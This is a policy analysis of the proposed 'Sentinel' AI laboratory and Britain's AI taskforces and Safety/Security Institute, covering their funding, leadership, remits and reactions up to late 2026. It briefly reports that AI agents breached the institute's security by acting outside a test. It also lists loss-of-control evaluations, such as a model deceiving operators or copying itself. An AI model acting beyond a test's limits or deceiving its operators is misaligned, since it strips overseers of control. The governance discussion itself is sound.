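The offer of public data is harder to defend. Good data makes models more capable, so the state would have been helping companies to advance in return for their cooperation on safety. Blair and Hague limited the offer to cases where it was "appropriate", but did not say which cases those were.

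The voluntary stage started well because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models. But access can mean as little as sending questions to a model, and a company that hands over its code gives away what its rivals most want. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* listed the risks to companies: researchers might copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), imitate the model from its answers, or learn enough about its design to replicate it. The paper predicted that these risks would make negotiations over access difficult. It suggested limiting membership and dividing up information so that few people saw all of it, which would reduce the risk but make a broad coalition harder to build.

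The order of events was also a problem, because compelling companies to cooperate depended on support from other countries. Those countries were more likely to support Sentinel once it had shown that it could examine the best models, which it could do only if the companies had already agreed. Voluntary cooperation might have been enough to start the process, but the plan had no way to restart it if one of the leading companies refused.

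### "Regulation is research; research is regulation"

The main idea Blair and Hague wanted policymakers to take from the Sentinel proposal was that regulating AI would have to be "an active research project". They pointed out that AI still lacked a predictive theory and that people kept discovering new abilities in models already in use. No regulator therefore knew enough to write a complete list of requirements and check companies against it.

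*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) recommended an approach like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, strict audits and risk assessments. Companies run most drug trials, and the regulator examines the results. This works because scientists broadly agree on how to run a trial. In 2023 there was no comparable agreement on how to show that an AI model was safe, so an agency that only read companies' submissions would have had no independent way to tell whether their tests were any good.

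Blair and Hague proposed that Sentinel advise on regulation on the basis of its research, and that Britain eventually set up an AI regulator alongside it. The regulator would need its own researchers or a laboratory close by. Its rules would have to change as tests of AI systems improved, which suits guidance better than detailed legislation. Sentinel would hire lawyers, economists and philosophers as well as scientists. Its work on evaluation would also support a British industry in AI assurance, the paid auditing of AI systems, with public contracts to get it started.

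Only the first half of the slogan is persuasive. A research finding does not oblige anyone to act. If Sentinel had shown that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a person with legal authority would still have had to decide whether the company could sell it. That decision involves weighing risks against benefits on behalf of the public, which scientists have no special claim to do. Frequent rule changes would also have made it harder for companies to plan, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know beforehand what it will have to prove at the end.

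It was also unclear how much regulating Sentinel itself would do. Blair and Hague described it as part adviser and as the future "brain" of an international regulator, but its five-year aim was to "form the international regulatory function". On launch day, a member of the report's team published a summary, *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, that simply called it a research laboratory and regulator.

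### CERN and the atomic agency

Blair and Hague said Sentinel would "loosely resemble a version of CERN for AI", referring to the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. They compared the regulator it would serve to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Both organisations grew out of the nuclear politics of the 1950s but otherwise have little in common.

| | CERN | IAEA | Sentinel, as proposed |
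|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Basic research in physics | Promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking for military use | Testing and controlling advanced AI |
| Subject of study or inspection | Particles | Nuclear sites and materials | Companies' models |
| Basis for its access | It owns the equipment | Agreements with states | Companies' consent, then perhaps law |
| Treatment of results | Open publication | Much of the inspection data stays confidential | Some open, some secret |

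The case for a CERN for AI rests on cost. In February Blair and Hague had argued that AI was becoming a "big science" like high-energy physics, in which scattered academic groups could not keep up without central facilities and billions of pounds. CERN's members pool their money to build machines that none of them would build alone. In AI, however, private companies had already built the machines, and a public laboratory would start behind them. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and avoid military work. Sentinel could not have promised to publish everything, because it would run secret tests and handle the companies' code.

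The phrase "CERN for AI" is vague. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described several versions, from a shared pool of computers for any large AI project to a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI. Sentinel was closest to the safety version. A paper published by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, criticised some proposals for not making clear whether their goal was safety or capability. Blair and Hague were clearer about their goal, although the exception for "safety improvements" made it less clear.

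The atomic agency, by contrast, mainly sets safety standards, carries out inspections, responds to emergencies and shares information, according to Lawfare. Its inspectors visit civil nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Afina and Lewis considered it extraordinarily successful at this, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. In an article published two weeks after the June report, but not in reply to it, they argued that the model would fail for AI. A bomb needs special materials such as plutonium, which leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose a secret programme from tiny samples. AI is mostly software, which leaves no such traces, and open-source models spread easily.

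That objection applies to only part of the plan. If a company submits a model for evaluation, nobody needs to detect it. But Sentinel's tests would not have helped with models that companies or governments do not declare. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggests in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that such an agency would instead track the supply of computing hardware, so that it could find and inspect the biggest data centres. He doubts that even this would be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

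Other researchers are divided on how well inspections could work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 articles that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common criticisms of an atomic agency for AI included the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of an event like Hiroshima to unite governments. One of the reviewed studies, however, argued that verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on chips. Many of the researchers thought it wrong to copy any single institution, and several wanted to combine features of different ones, including CERN and the IAEA. Blair and Hague also combined models, but the researchers' proposals often divided the functions among more than one body.

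### Could one body do both?

Combining research and inspection has some precedent. The IAEA's own laboratories analyse the samples that inspectors bring back. But that research serves the inspections, and outside scientists do not have free access to it. The same staff at Sentinel would have had to run both an open international research programme and a confidential inspection service, using material that companies had supplied on condition that it stayed secret.

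*International Institutions for Advanced AI* separated research from governance. It described an "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, that would do technical research with access to companies' models. A different organisation would set standards and might monitor whether countries followed them. The paper suggested merging the research project with a panel that built scientific consensus, or with a body that developed and distributed AI, but not with the governance organisation.

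Sentinel would probably have worked best as a laboratory that published its methods and reported its findings to a regulator, with the regulator making the decisions and answering for them. Blair and Hague's proposal for a regulator alongside Sentinel was close to this, but their five-year aim conflicted with it.

Sentinel's dependence on AI companies would have been a harder problem than its organisational structure. Many regulators depend on the firms they oversee, as bank supervisors rely on banks' figures and aviation authorities on manufacturers' engineers. Bank supervisors can still act against a bank's wishes because a bank without a licence has to close. Sentinel would have begun with no such power. If it had published a result that damaged a company, that company could have refused to hand over its next model, and the director would have known this when deciding what to publish.

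Staffing would have added to the pressure. Blair and Hague chose Britain partly because DeepMind's headquarters had drawn exceptional researchers to London, so Sentinel would have recruited from the company it most needed to examine. The June report's acknowledgements list three DeepMind employees, which is normal for a policy paper but shows how few sources of expertise there were. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raised the opposite concern, that a public project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they could do the most good. To prevent this, it proposed dual appointments, which would keep the expertise inside companies but worsen the conflict of interest.

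The laboratory could still have done this job, but it would have needed legal powers early, before it had to give a powerful company bad news. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger version of this argument. It holds that enforcement is the bottleneck and that a research centre without enforcement powers does not change companies' incentives. The post is too dismissive of research, since a regulator with powers but no reliable tests would be guessing. Its criticism is fair, however, when applied to a plan that began with a laboratory and left most of its powers to future international agreement.

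Other governments would also have had to trust a British institution. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to launch Sentinel at once and invite others afterwards. They promised that Britain would not charge members a premium or use membership as leverage in other negotiations, as they thought the EU had done with its Horizon Europe research programme. This approach might have worked with allies but would have appealed less to China, which Blair and Hague elsewhere wanted to engage on AI safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement American dominance. Britain was not dominant in AI, so its plan would have aroused less suspicion, but a global regulator could hardly have remained a British laboratory that other countries were invited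 to join.

The five-year aim looks very optimistic. Britain and several other countries had their own safety institutes by the time of the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but Chatham House noted after the summit that there was still no single global institution to promote or research safer AI.

### Where the idea came from

Sentinel combined two recommendations from the February 2023 report. The first was for the elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, which at that point was meant to give the state ownership of general-purpose AI. In the second, under the heading of international partnerships, Blair and Hague asked Britain to "initiate and lead a multilateral scientific effort at the forefront of AI", and named CERN, ITER and the International Space Station as inspirations. They feared a "race to the bottom" in which AI advanced faster than anyone could control it, and thought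 Britain had limited time to use its strength in the field.

The February version focused more on building AI than on checking it. The effort would ensure that AI developed safely, in line with "our values" and under liberal democratic control, but the proposal included no evaluations or inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cited the February report among proposals to develop advanced AI or share access to it, and cited other sources for the idea of a safety project. By June, safety work had become the main purpose, and the proposal drew comparisons with the atomic agency as well as CERN.

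That comparison was already popular in Downing Street. In early June, NDTV relayed a *Times* report that Sunak's officials were considering a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* named CERN as a second inspiration. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described a three-part plan that Sunak was taking to Washington on 6 June: a summit in Britain, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under CERN's auspices.

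All this was public a week before Blair and Hague's report. They can claim to have proposed a CERN-like project months earlier, but others also paired CERN with the atomic agency, so the pairing's appearance in later policy would not be evidence of their influence. Their plan was distinctive in trying to base both functions on one laboratory, whereas Sunak's plan had two bodies. Their list of red lines was also much more specific than anything in the accounts of his trip.

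### First reactions

The angriest response came from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose AI work Blair and Hague wanted to replace with Sentinel. Its director, Adrian Smith, told Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely and that its comments on the Turing were "ill-informed". He said the government needed a trusted adviser on the risks of AI and that the Turing was uniquely placed to be one. Smith had an obvious interest, though he was due to step down that September. The paper's acknowledgements lend some support to his complaint about consultation. They name people from AI companies, Oxford, Cambridge and several policy institutes, but nobody listed as working for the Turing.

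Verdict, a technology news site, called the report "highly critical" and treated it as a blow to Sunak's campaign for British leadership in AI. It also wrote that Blair and Hague wanted funding on the scale of HS2 to build the laboratory. That was a misreading, since the HS2 comparison covered science and technology much more broadly and Sentinel's benchmark was DeepMind's budget. Hague may have encouraged the confusion at a Times education conference, where he wondered whether people would later question spending £100 billion on a railway and £1 billion on a supercomputer for AI.

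The political response was less hostile than Verdict's account suggests. Sunak had already begun to take a similar approach, and on the day of publication the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, promised stronger regulation than the government was offering. Neither man had to take a position on Sentinel. The lead author, Benedict Macon-Cooney, did not dwell on safety in the statement The Independent printed. He spoke of a race against time and "the next generation of superstar companies", and said existing institutional approaches to AI were not working.

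Two days after publication, Blair gave an interview to the technology site Sifted. Tim Smith (2023) reported in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain* that Blair was unsure how several of the recommendations would work in practice. Asked how to protect children from AI tutors that made things up, Blair said he did not know exactly and that policymakers and "changemakers" needed to be in deep conversation. He was also unsure how to enforce labels on deepfakes when anyone could edit them out. Smith presented these answers as vague, and they were, but a government that cannot answer such questions has a use for a laboratory that can investigate them.

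## A taskforce answering to the Prime Minister

Sentinel would have taken years to set up, so Blair and Hague looked for quicker results from the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced in March 2023 and funded in April. They supported its creation, and most of their advice concerned how much freedom it should have.

Blair and Hague wanted the head of the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, who would shield it from normal Whitehall procedure. It would recruit its own team instead of inheriting an existing unit, and Parliament would legislate if necessary to give it the same freedoms as the Vaccine Taskforce. The Treasury would not be able to hold up its investments by asking for a business case. They said the taskforce needed more than £100 million, but did not say how much more. They suggested that it might spend the money on recruitment, research,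 semiconductors, rented laboratories or trials of AI in public services.

The taskforce would work in two phases. In the first, its staff would explore where they could be most useful, and could already make investments. They would then submit a list of priorities to the prime minister for approval. In the second phase, they would pursue those priorities while keeping some money for further exploration. The overall objectives Blair and Hague set were to create "safe, democratic AI" and to get AI into use for the public good.

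Blair and Hague also proposed a "tour of duty", borrowed from the United States, in which technical experts and executives from industry would spend a year in government. In return, AI companies would take in senior officials. A year is long enough to teach colleagues how a company trains and releases a model, but short for building a testing programme. The visitors would also return to their employers knowing a good deal about how the government tested models. Blair and Hague wanted a light code of conduct for these visitors, and called long processes and paperwork "the enemy".

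### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in the spring of 2020. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it and reported to Boris Johnson, the prime minister. Her team ordered several vaccines before trials had shown which worked, knowing that some of the money would probably be wasted.

Six years later, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence looked back at why this had gone well. Coleman works on innovation policy at the University of Oxford, and Lawrence is a former Treasury special adviser. They credit clear, measurable aims, such as the number of doses delivered by a certain date, as well as a protected budget, fast ministerial approval, and a willingness to take quick bets as venture capitalists do.

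Ministers could relax the usual checks on vaccine spending because it would soon be obvious whether the vaccines had arrived. One of those checks is the Treasury business case, in which officials estimate costs and benefits and compare alternatives before they get the money. Blair and Hague fairly objected that this assumes people know beforehand what research will discover. But their AI taskforce would have had neither a business case nor a fixed goal during its exploratory phase, so there would have been little to judge its spending against.

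Blair and Hague said the taskforce should partly resemble an office of an Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American type of public funder whose managers back risky projects with little interference. These agencies usually limit the risk by hiring managers for a few years at a time and closing projects that disappoint. Blair and Hague did not propose similar limits, or a cap on spending until the prime minister had approved the priorities.

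Blair and Hague conceded that the comparison with vaccines was imperfect. Kate Bingham's Vaccine Taskforce had a simple instruction, to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas the AI taskforce would first have to identify the problem it should solve. They warned that setting a precise mission too early would lock in whatever people believed about AI at the time. They also thought the Vaccine Taskforce had been able to work mainly with laboratories and drug companies, while the AI taskforce would have to deal with much of Whitehall.

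Coleman and Lawrence remember the second point differently, and describe a vaccine unit that worked through several departments. Both accounts could be right. In 2020 every department wanted a vaccine, so few officials had a reason to obstruct the unit. An AI taskforce trying to change how the benefits system handles claims would be asking officials to put up with disruption and take the blame for mistakes. The prime minister's support would therefore matter more for AI than it did for vaccines, while protection from Whitehall's procedures would matter less because the taskforce would still need departments to cooperate.

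### What the government had promised in April

Ministers agreed to the main recommendation seven weeks before Blair and Hague made it. On 24 April, the UK government announced in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, that the taskforce would "report directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary". It also said that the taskforce would be modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce and have an expert chair.

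Blair and Hague knew about the launch and cited the £100 million, yet their executive summary still listed reporting directly to the prime minister as a change they wanted. They may have meant that the taskforce should report to the prime minister alone, but they did not object to the technology secretary's role. Or they may have doubted that the promise would last. *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, a summary published the same day by a member of their team, warned of a step backwards if the key AI bodies did not end up reporting to the prime minister.

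On 18 June, five days after the report, the UK government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He would report to both Sunak and the technology secretary, as set out in April.

| Blair and Hague's request, 13 June 2023 | Already public | The government's position on 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Head reports directly to the prime minister | Promised on 24 April, jointly with the technology secretary | Unchanged |
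| Freedoms like the Vaccine Taskforce's | Named as the model on 24 April | "The same agility and delegated authority", with no mention of legislation |
| More than £100 million | "Initial" £100 million | Still an initial £100 million |
| An exploratory phase before any mission | Sunak had assigned the money to safety research on 12 June | Safety research before the autumn summit |

The phrase about delegated authority is the most likely sign of the report's influence, since it did not appear in the April announcement and Blair and Hague had just asked for an "agile and highly empowered unit". It is weak evidence, because anyone who admired the Vaccine Taskforce might have written the same thing, and the government had praised that taskforce in print since April. Five days would also have been very little time to find a chair and agree terms with him. Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal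 holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, which he and the department must have discussed beforehand.

The proposal for an exploratory phase was out of date when it appeared, because Blair and Hague were advising Sunak to wait when he had already picked a mission. In April the government had planned to invest £100 million in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services. The day before the proposal appeared, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said that with the same £100 million for the taskforce Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government".

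Sunak's choice of a narrow mission had practical advantages. Hogarth could tell recruits exactly what they would be doing, and with a summit in the autumn, ministers could tell by November whether he had made progress. Several months spent looking for opportunities around Whitehall would have been harder to justify to either group. But Blair and Hague's warning about current assumptions was also reasonable, because Sunak chose the mission during a few weeks of unusually intense public alarm about AI.

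### Who influenced Sunak

That alarm had been growing since March, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on the most powerful systems. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the letter as background when it reported the April launch. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, according to BusinessCloud's report of Sunak's speech.

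Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. The three men agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The joint statement still said that the taskforce was partly meant to improve public services, but added that it would develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could use.

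Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the three executives who had been in Downing Street all signed it.

Sunak connected these warnings with his policy in his speech of 12 June, saying that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all" and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on safety. The dates are consistent with this explanation, though politicians' stated reasons are not always their real ones. The UK government's *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, which previewed the speech, also put the taskforce in charge of British work on AI safety.

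The companies' own interests are a reason to treat their advice with care. A government research unit that needed their models would have reason to stay on good terms with them, and talk of extinction also advertised how powerful their products might become. This concern hardly applies to Hinton, who had left his job to give the same warning.

Hogarth's appointment supports the same conclusion. He had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that the world had to slow down the race to "God-like AI". His concern about extreme risks was therefore public before he was made chair, and two months before the June report.

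A different group of advisers wanted Britain to have more AI of its own. Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT and a member of the AI Council, told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race" and should invest nationally in large language models. Tech Monitor reported his remarks alongside the announcement of the taskforce in March. Blair and Hague had taken this view in February, and any influence they had on the taskforce probably dates from then rather than from June.

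Neither Sunak's speech nor the announcement of Hogarth's appointment mentioned the report, but it may still have had some influence. With a former Labour prime minister and a former Conservative leader asking him to spend more, Sunak may have faced less political risk in spending public money on a danger that many voters had never heard of. The report may also have made it easier for Labour to keep the taskforce's successor after the 2024 election. Both effects are plausible, but Sunak had committed himself before the report came out, and Labour had its own reasons to support work on AI safety.

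### The taskforce from June to November 2023

Hogarth wrote in his first progress report, on 7 September, that the department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. By the time he reported, the government had renamed his unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, which suited its narrower purpose because "frontier" refers only to the most capable models.

The same progress report introduced an advisory board that combined expertise in AI research and national security. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, the head of Mila; Paul Christiano, an AI researcher; and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Matt Clifford was vice-chair. Hogarth had recruited Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor of machine learning, as research director and enlisted outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. By the end of October, Jade Leung had joined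 from OpenAI.

Hogarth hired roughly as Blair and Hague had asked. He quickly built a new team from universities and AI companies, although the department remained the employer. Direct access to the prime minister probably helped, because a researcher who could earn far more at a company might still join government for a chance to influence its leader. The approaching summit must have helped too, and the two effects cannot be separated.

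The companies' promise of "early or priority access" to their models was harder to assess. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what they would share. Early access would let researchers test a model before the public could use it, but the word "or" allowed a company to offer only priority access, which might mean no more than being first to use a model on the day of its release. The government did not announce a deadline or a list of models, so an outsider could not have told whether a company had broken its promise.

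Staff costs could have used only a small part of the £100 million by November. Even 20 researchers paid £300,000 a year each, far above normal civil-service pay, would have cost £2.5 million over five months. Computing was likely to cost more. So in its first months the taskforce was less constrained by money than Blair and Hague had feared, and finding people who could use the money well was harder.

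The change of mission ended the April plan for public services, under which the government had expected pilots by late October. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, the work on public services and British capability stayed in the department, and ministers announced a separate Cabinet Office team, the Incubator for AI, to build tools for civil servants. Blair and Hague had wanted one taskforce to pursue both safety and adoption. The split was probably sensible, since people who can find dangerous abilities in a model may not be good at shortening hospital waiting lists. But after November, only the safety work kept the status the taskforce had held.

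### A second taskforce under Andy Burnham

The idea returned in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* reported that he announced an AI Taskforce on his first day. He also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created three years earlier with Blair and Hague's approval.

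The UK government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, set out where the department's work would go. Science and innovation joined business and trade in one department. The Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services, went to the culture department, along with telecoms and online safety. Burnham moved AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute to the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government explained that it made the changes because technology was part of every industry and public service rather than a separate sector.

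On 24 July the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named Patrick Vallance, science minister until that week, as the taskforce's chair. It described him as best known for leading the Vaccine Taskforce, which overstates his role, because Bingham chaired it. But Vallance had pushed for its creation and was the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, so he knew the model firsthand.

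Vallance reports only to the prime minister, which is closer to what Blair and Hague wanted than Hogarth's arrangement was. But the taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Markson (2026) gave the same two reporting lines in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, is also supposed to lead the taskforce. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a senior official, would lead it too, presumably by running it day to day. If Vallance and Narayan disagree about a priority, the staff answer to Narayan, but Vallance can go to Burnham. Blair and Hague had wanted to give one person clear authority to avoid this kind of arrangement.

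The two taskforces also have different remits. By the time Hogarth took over in 2023, the government wanted research into the risks of AI, and growth and public services came second. Vallance's job is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country", and to direct the government's overall AI strategy. The AI Security Institute already researches dangerous models. The 2026 taskforce's remit resembles the one that ministers described in April 2023, before Sunak turned the first taskforce towards safety. It takes up the second of Blair and Hague's objectives, which the first taskforce had largely dropped.

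The Vaccine Taskforce's approach is harder to apply to this job. The government again cited that model, saying it showed what an empowered unit with a clear line to the prime minister could do. But growth has many causes, and public services have no single output to count, as the vaccine programme had doses delivered. If waiting times fall in 2028, it will be difficult to tell how much the taskforce contributed. The launch announcement did not include a budget, numerical targets or new legal powers, so the taskforce began with political backing but few of the other features that Coleman and Lawrence credit for the vaccine programme's success.

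Coleman and Lawrence would solve this by giving the taskforce a narrower aim. They want it to secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI for Britain before the next election, and they argue that it will have failed if it only gets civil servants to use AI a little more. Their suggestions include offering American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in exchange for a promise of access, and setting a target for the computing power needed to keep essential services running if foreign models are cut off. They would also let the taskforce give orders to departments that hold up progress, such as those responsible for energy and planning.

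Their proposal is closer to the vaccine model than the official remit is, because it involves foreign suppliers, a product and a date. Officials could check whether a contract existed and whether enough computers had been installed. But a vaccine order was complete once the doses arrived, while access to an AI model has to continue for years. The US government could cut off that access again, as it did in June. Giving the taskforce power over other departments would also cause disputes that only the prime minister could settle, and he has limited time for them.

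### The cost of breaking up the department

Universities and technology organisations objected to the reorganisation when details first emerged, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that peers used an urgent question on 22 July to press the government on its plans and funding for AI and science.

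The most detailed case against closing DSIT came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the department was a rare example of a well-planned reorganisation. It had struggled for influence at first, but was becoming established when Burnham closed it. Restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and the people affected spend months working out who is responsible for what. If the department was too weak, she wrote, the prime minister could have given it more support.

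Dunlop's strongest point is that the taskforce is supposed to spread AI through the public sector, but the engineers who build the government's AI tools, including the Incubator for AI, belong to the Government Digital Service, which is now in the culture department. Narayan has responsibilities in two departments, and neither employs those engineers. She also points out that the digital service struggled to change other departments when it was based in the Cabinet Office, so a place at the centre of government does not guarantee their cooperation.

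Burnham's supporters could reply that the science department had specialists but could not make the health or welfare departments act, and AI in public services depends mostly on those departments. That is a reasonable argument for a small unit at the centre. It is a weaker argument for abolishing the science department, because Sunak's taskforce reported to the prime minister while its staff worked in DSIT, and it built a respected research team in five months.

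Some of the confusion that Dunlop predicted soon appeared. On 3 August, two weeks after Downing Street confirmed that DSIT was closing, the House of Commons science committee wrote to three departments to ask what the closure meant in practice. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that the committee wanted to know where DSIT's teams would end up.

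### The taskforce's work since July

Most of the public news about the taskforce since its launch has been about its people. Ilott's appointment linked it to the first taskforce, because he had been a founding director of the institute that grew out of that earlier body. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung, who had joined Hogarth's team in 2023, would be the new taskforce's security adviser.

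Leung gave up her full-time post as the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September, for personal reasons. The July fact sheet had described the post as supporting the taskforce, and the government promised to appoint a successor "in due course". She holds her new role alongside the vice-chair's post at the institute and a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

In November Burnham himself turned to safety. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the 28th, and two days later told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out his call for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. He hoped to reach it during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also ordered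 an investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible.

Sunak had changed in much the same way in the spring of 2023. He launched a taskforce to improve growth and public services, but within two months, after meeting the heads of the same companies, he was talking about extreme risks. He then turned the taskforce into a safety body. Burnham did not need to create one because he already had the AI Security Institute. He asked the institute to publish the warning it had given him and to draft international standards. The recent Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

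Burnham's office did not mention the taskforce when it announced all this. It did set out plans for a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks. A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments, which a taskforce without legal powers cannot do. The two could work well together if Vallance's team prepares the decisions and the committee enforces them. But the committee's job overlaps with the taskforce's responsibility for AI strategy, and the government has not explained how it will divide the work.

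## The AI Safety Institute compared with Sentinel

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute made the taskforce permanent and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth, its researchers and its advisory board. Britain had a state body that tested advanced AI less than five months after Blair and Hague proposed Sentinel.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its first evaluations would cover four subjects: misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; harm to society, including bias and manipulation;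 the strength of a model's safeguards; and loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The department gave a reason for public testing that Blair and Hague had missed, which was that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work, a tester may need information that governments cannot share with a private company. This is a better argument for a state laboratory than the commercial pressure on AI firms, because the firms could not do these tests properly even if they wanted to.

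The same document limited the institute's authority. The institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. If its researchers find that a model is dangerous, they can tell the company and ministers, who then decide what to do.

The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, also has no legal existence of its own. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department, which Burnham abolished in July 2026. Parliament did not pass a law to create the institute, and ministers could close it without one. ARIA, whose freedoms Blair and Hague wanted for Sentinel, is much harder to close because its founding law stops ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years.

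| | Sentinel, as proposed in June 2023 | The institute in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models | Core task | Core task |
| Funding | Enough for cutting-edge work, with £1 billion a year as a reference | Probably no more than £100 million a year at first, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of a leading company's laboratory | Two directors, with technical experts in other senior posts |
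| Hiring | Freedoms like ARIA's, through legislation if necessary | Part of a government department |
| Information security | Strong enough to prevent leaks and contain dangerous systems | Breached in 2026, when AI agents acted outside a test |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Advice to a regulator | "Brain" of a British and an international regulator | Advises ministers and existing regulators |
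| International membership | Other countries could join | Agreements with other countries' institutes |
| New kinds of AI | One of three objectives | Some grants, with most of the work left to other bodies |

### Staff, directors and money

Hiring turned out to be less of a problem than Blair and Hague had feared. Early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By October 2026 it had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It hired them without ARIA's legal exemptions. As part of a government department, the institute is also covered by the Freedom of Information Act, an advantage ARIA's model lacks, though security exemptions would protect much of the institute's work from disclosure.

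Blair and Hague insisted that a technical expert lead Sentinel. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* gives the institute's current directors as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). De Zoete, who was Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023, came from politics and business. Others hold the scientific authority, including the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the former chief technology officer, who became vice-chair in September. The institute has still done serious research under this arrangement. The turnover at the top is more worrying. Adam Beaumont was director as recently as December 2025, and the institute depends heavily on its relationships with companies because it cannot compel them to cooperate.

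The gap in funding is much larger. In November 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The department gave no figure, but the taskforce's whole initial budget was £100 million, so one year's share is unlikely to have exceeded that. Even £100 million is only a tenth of Blair and Hague's £1 billion benchmark.

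In October 2026 HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million. If the institute received all of it in a single year, on top of £100 million, it would have £220 million, less than a quarter of what DeepMind was spending before its merger. The institute's resources are somewhat greater than its cash budget, because it has priority access to the AI Research Resource, computing power it would otherwise have to rent.

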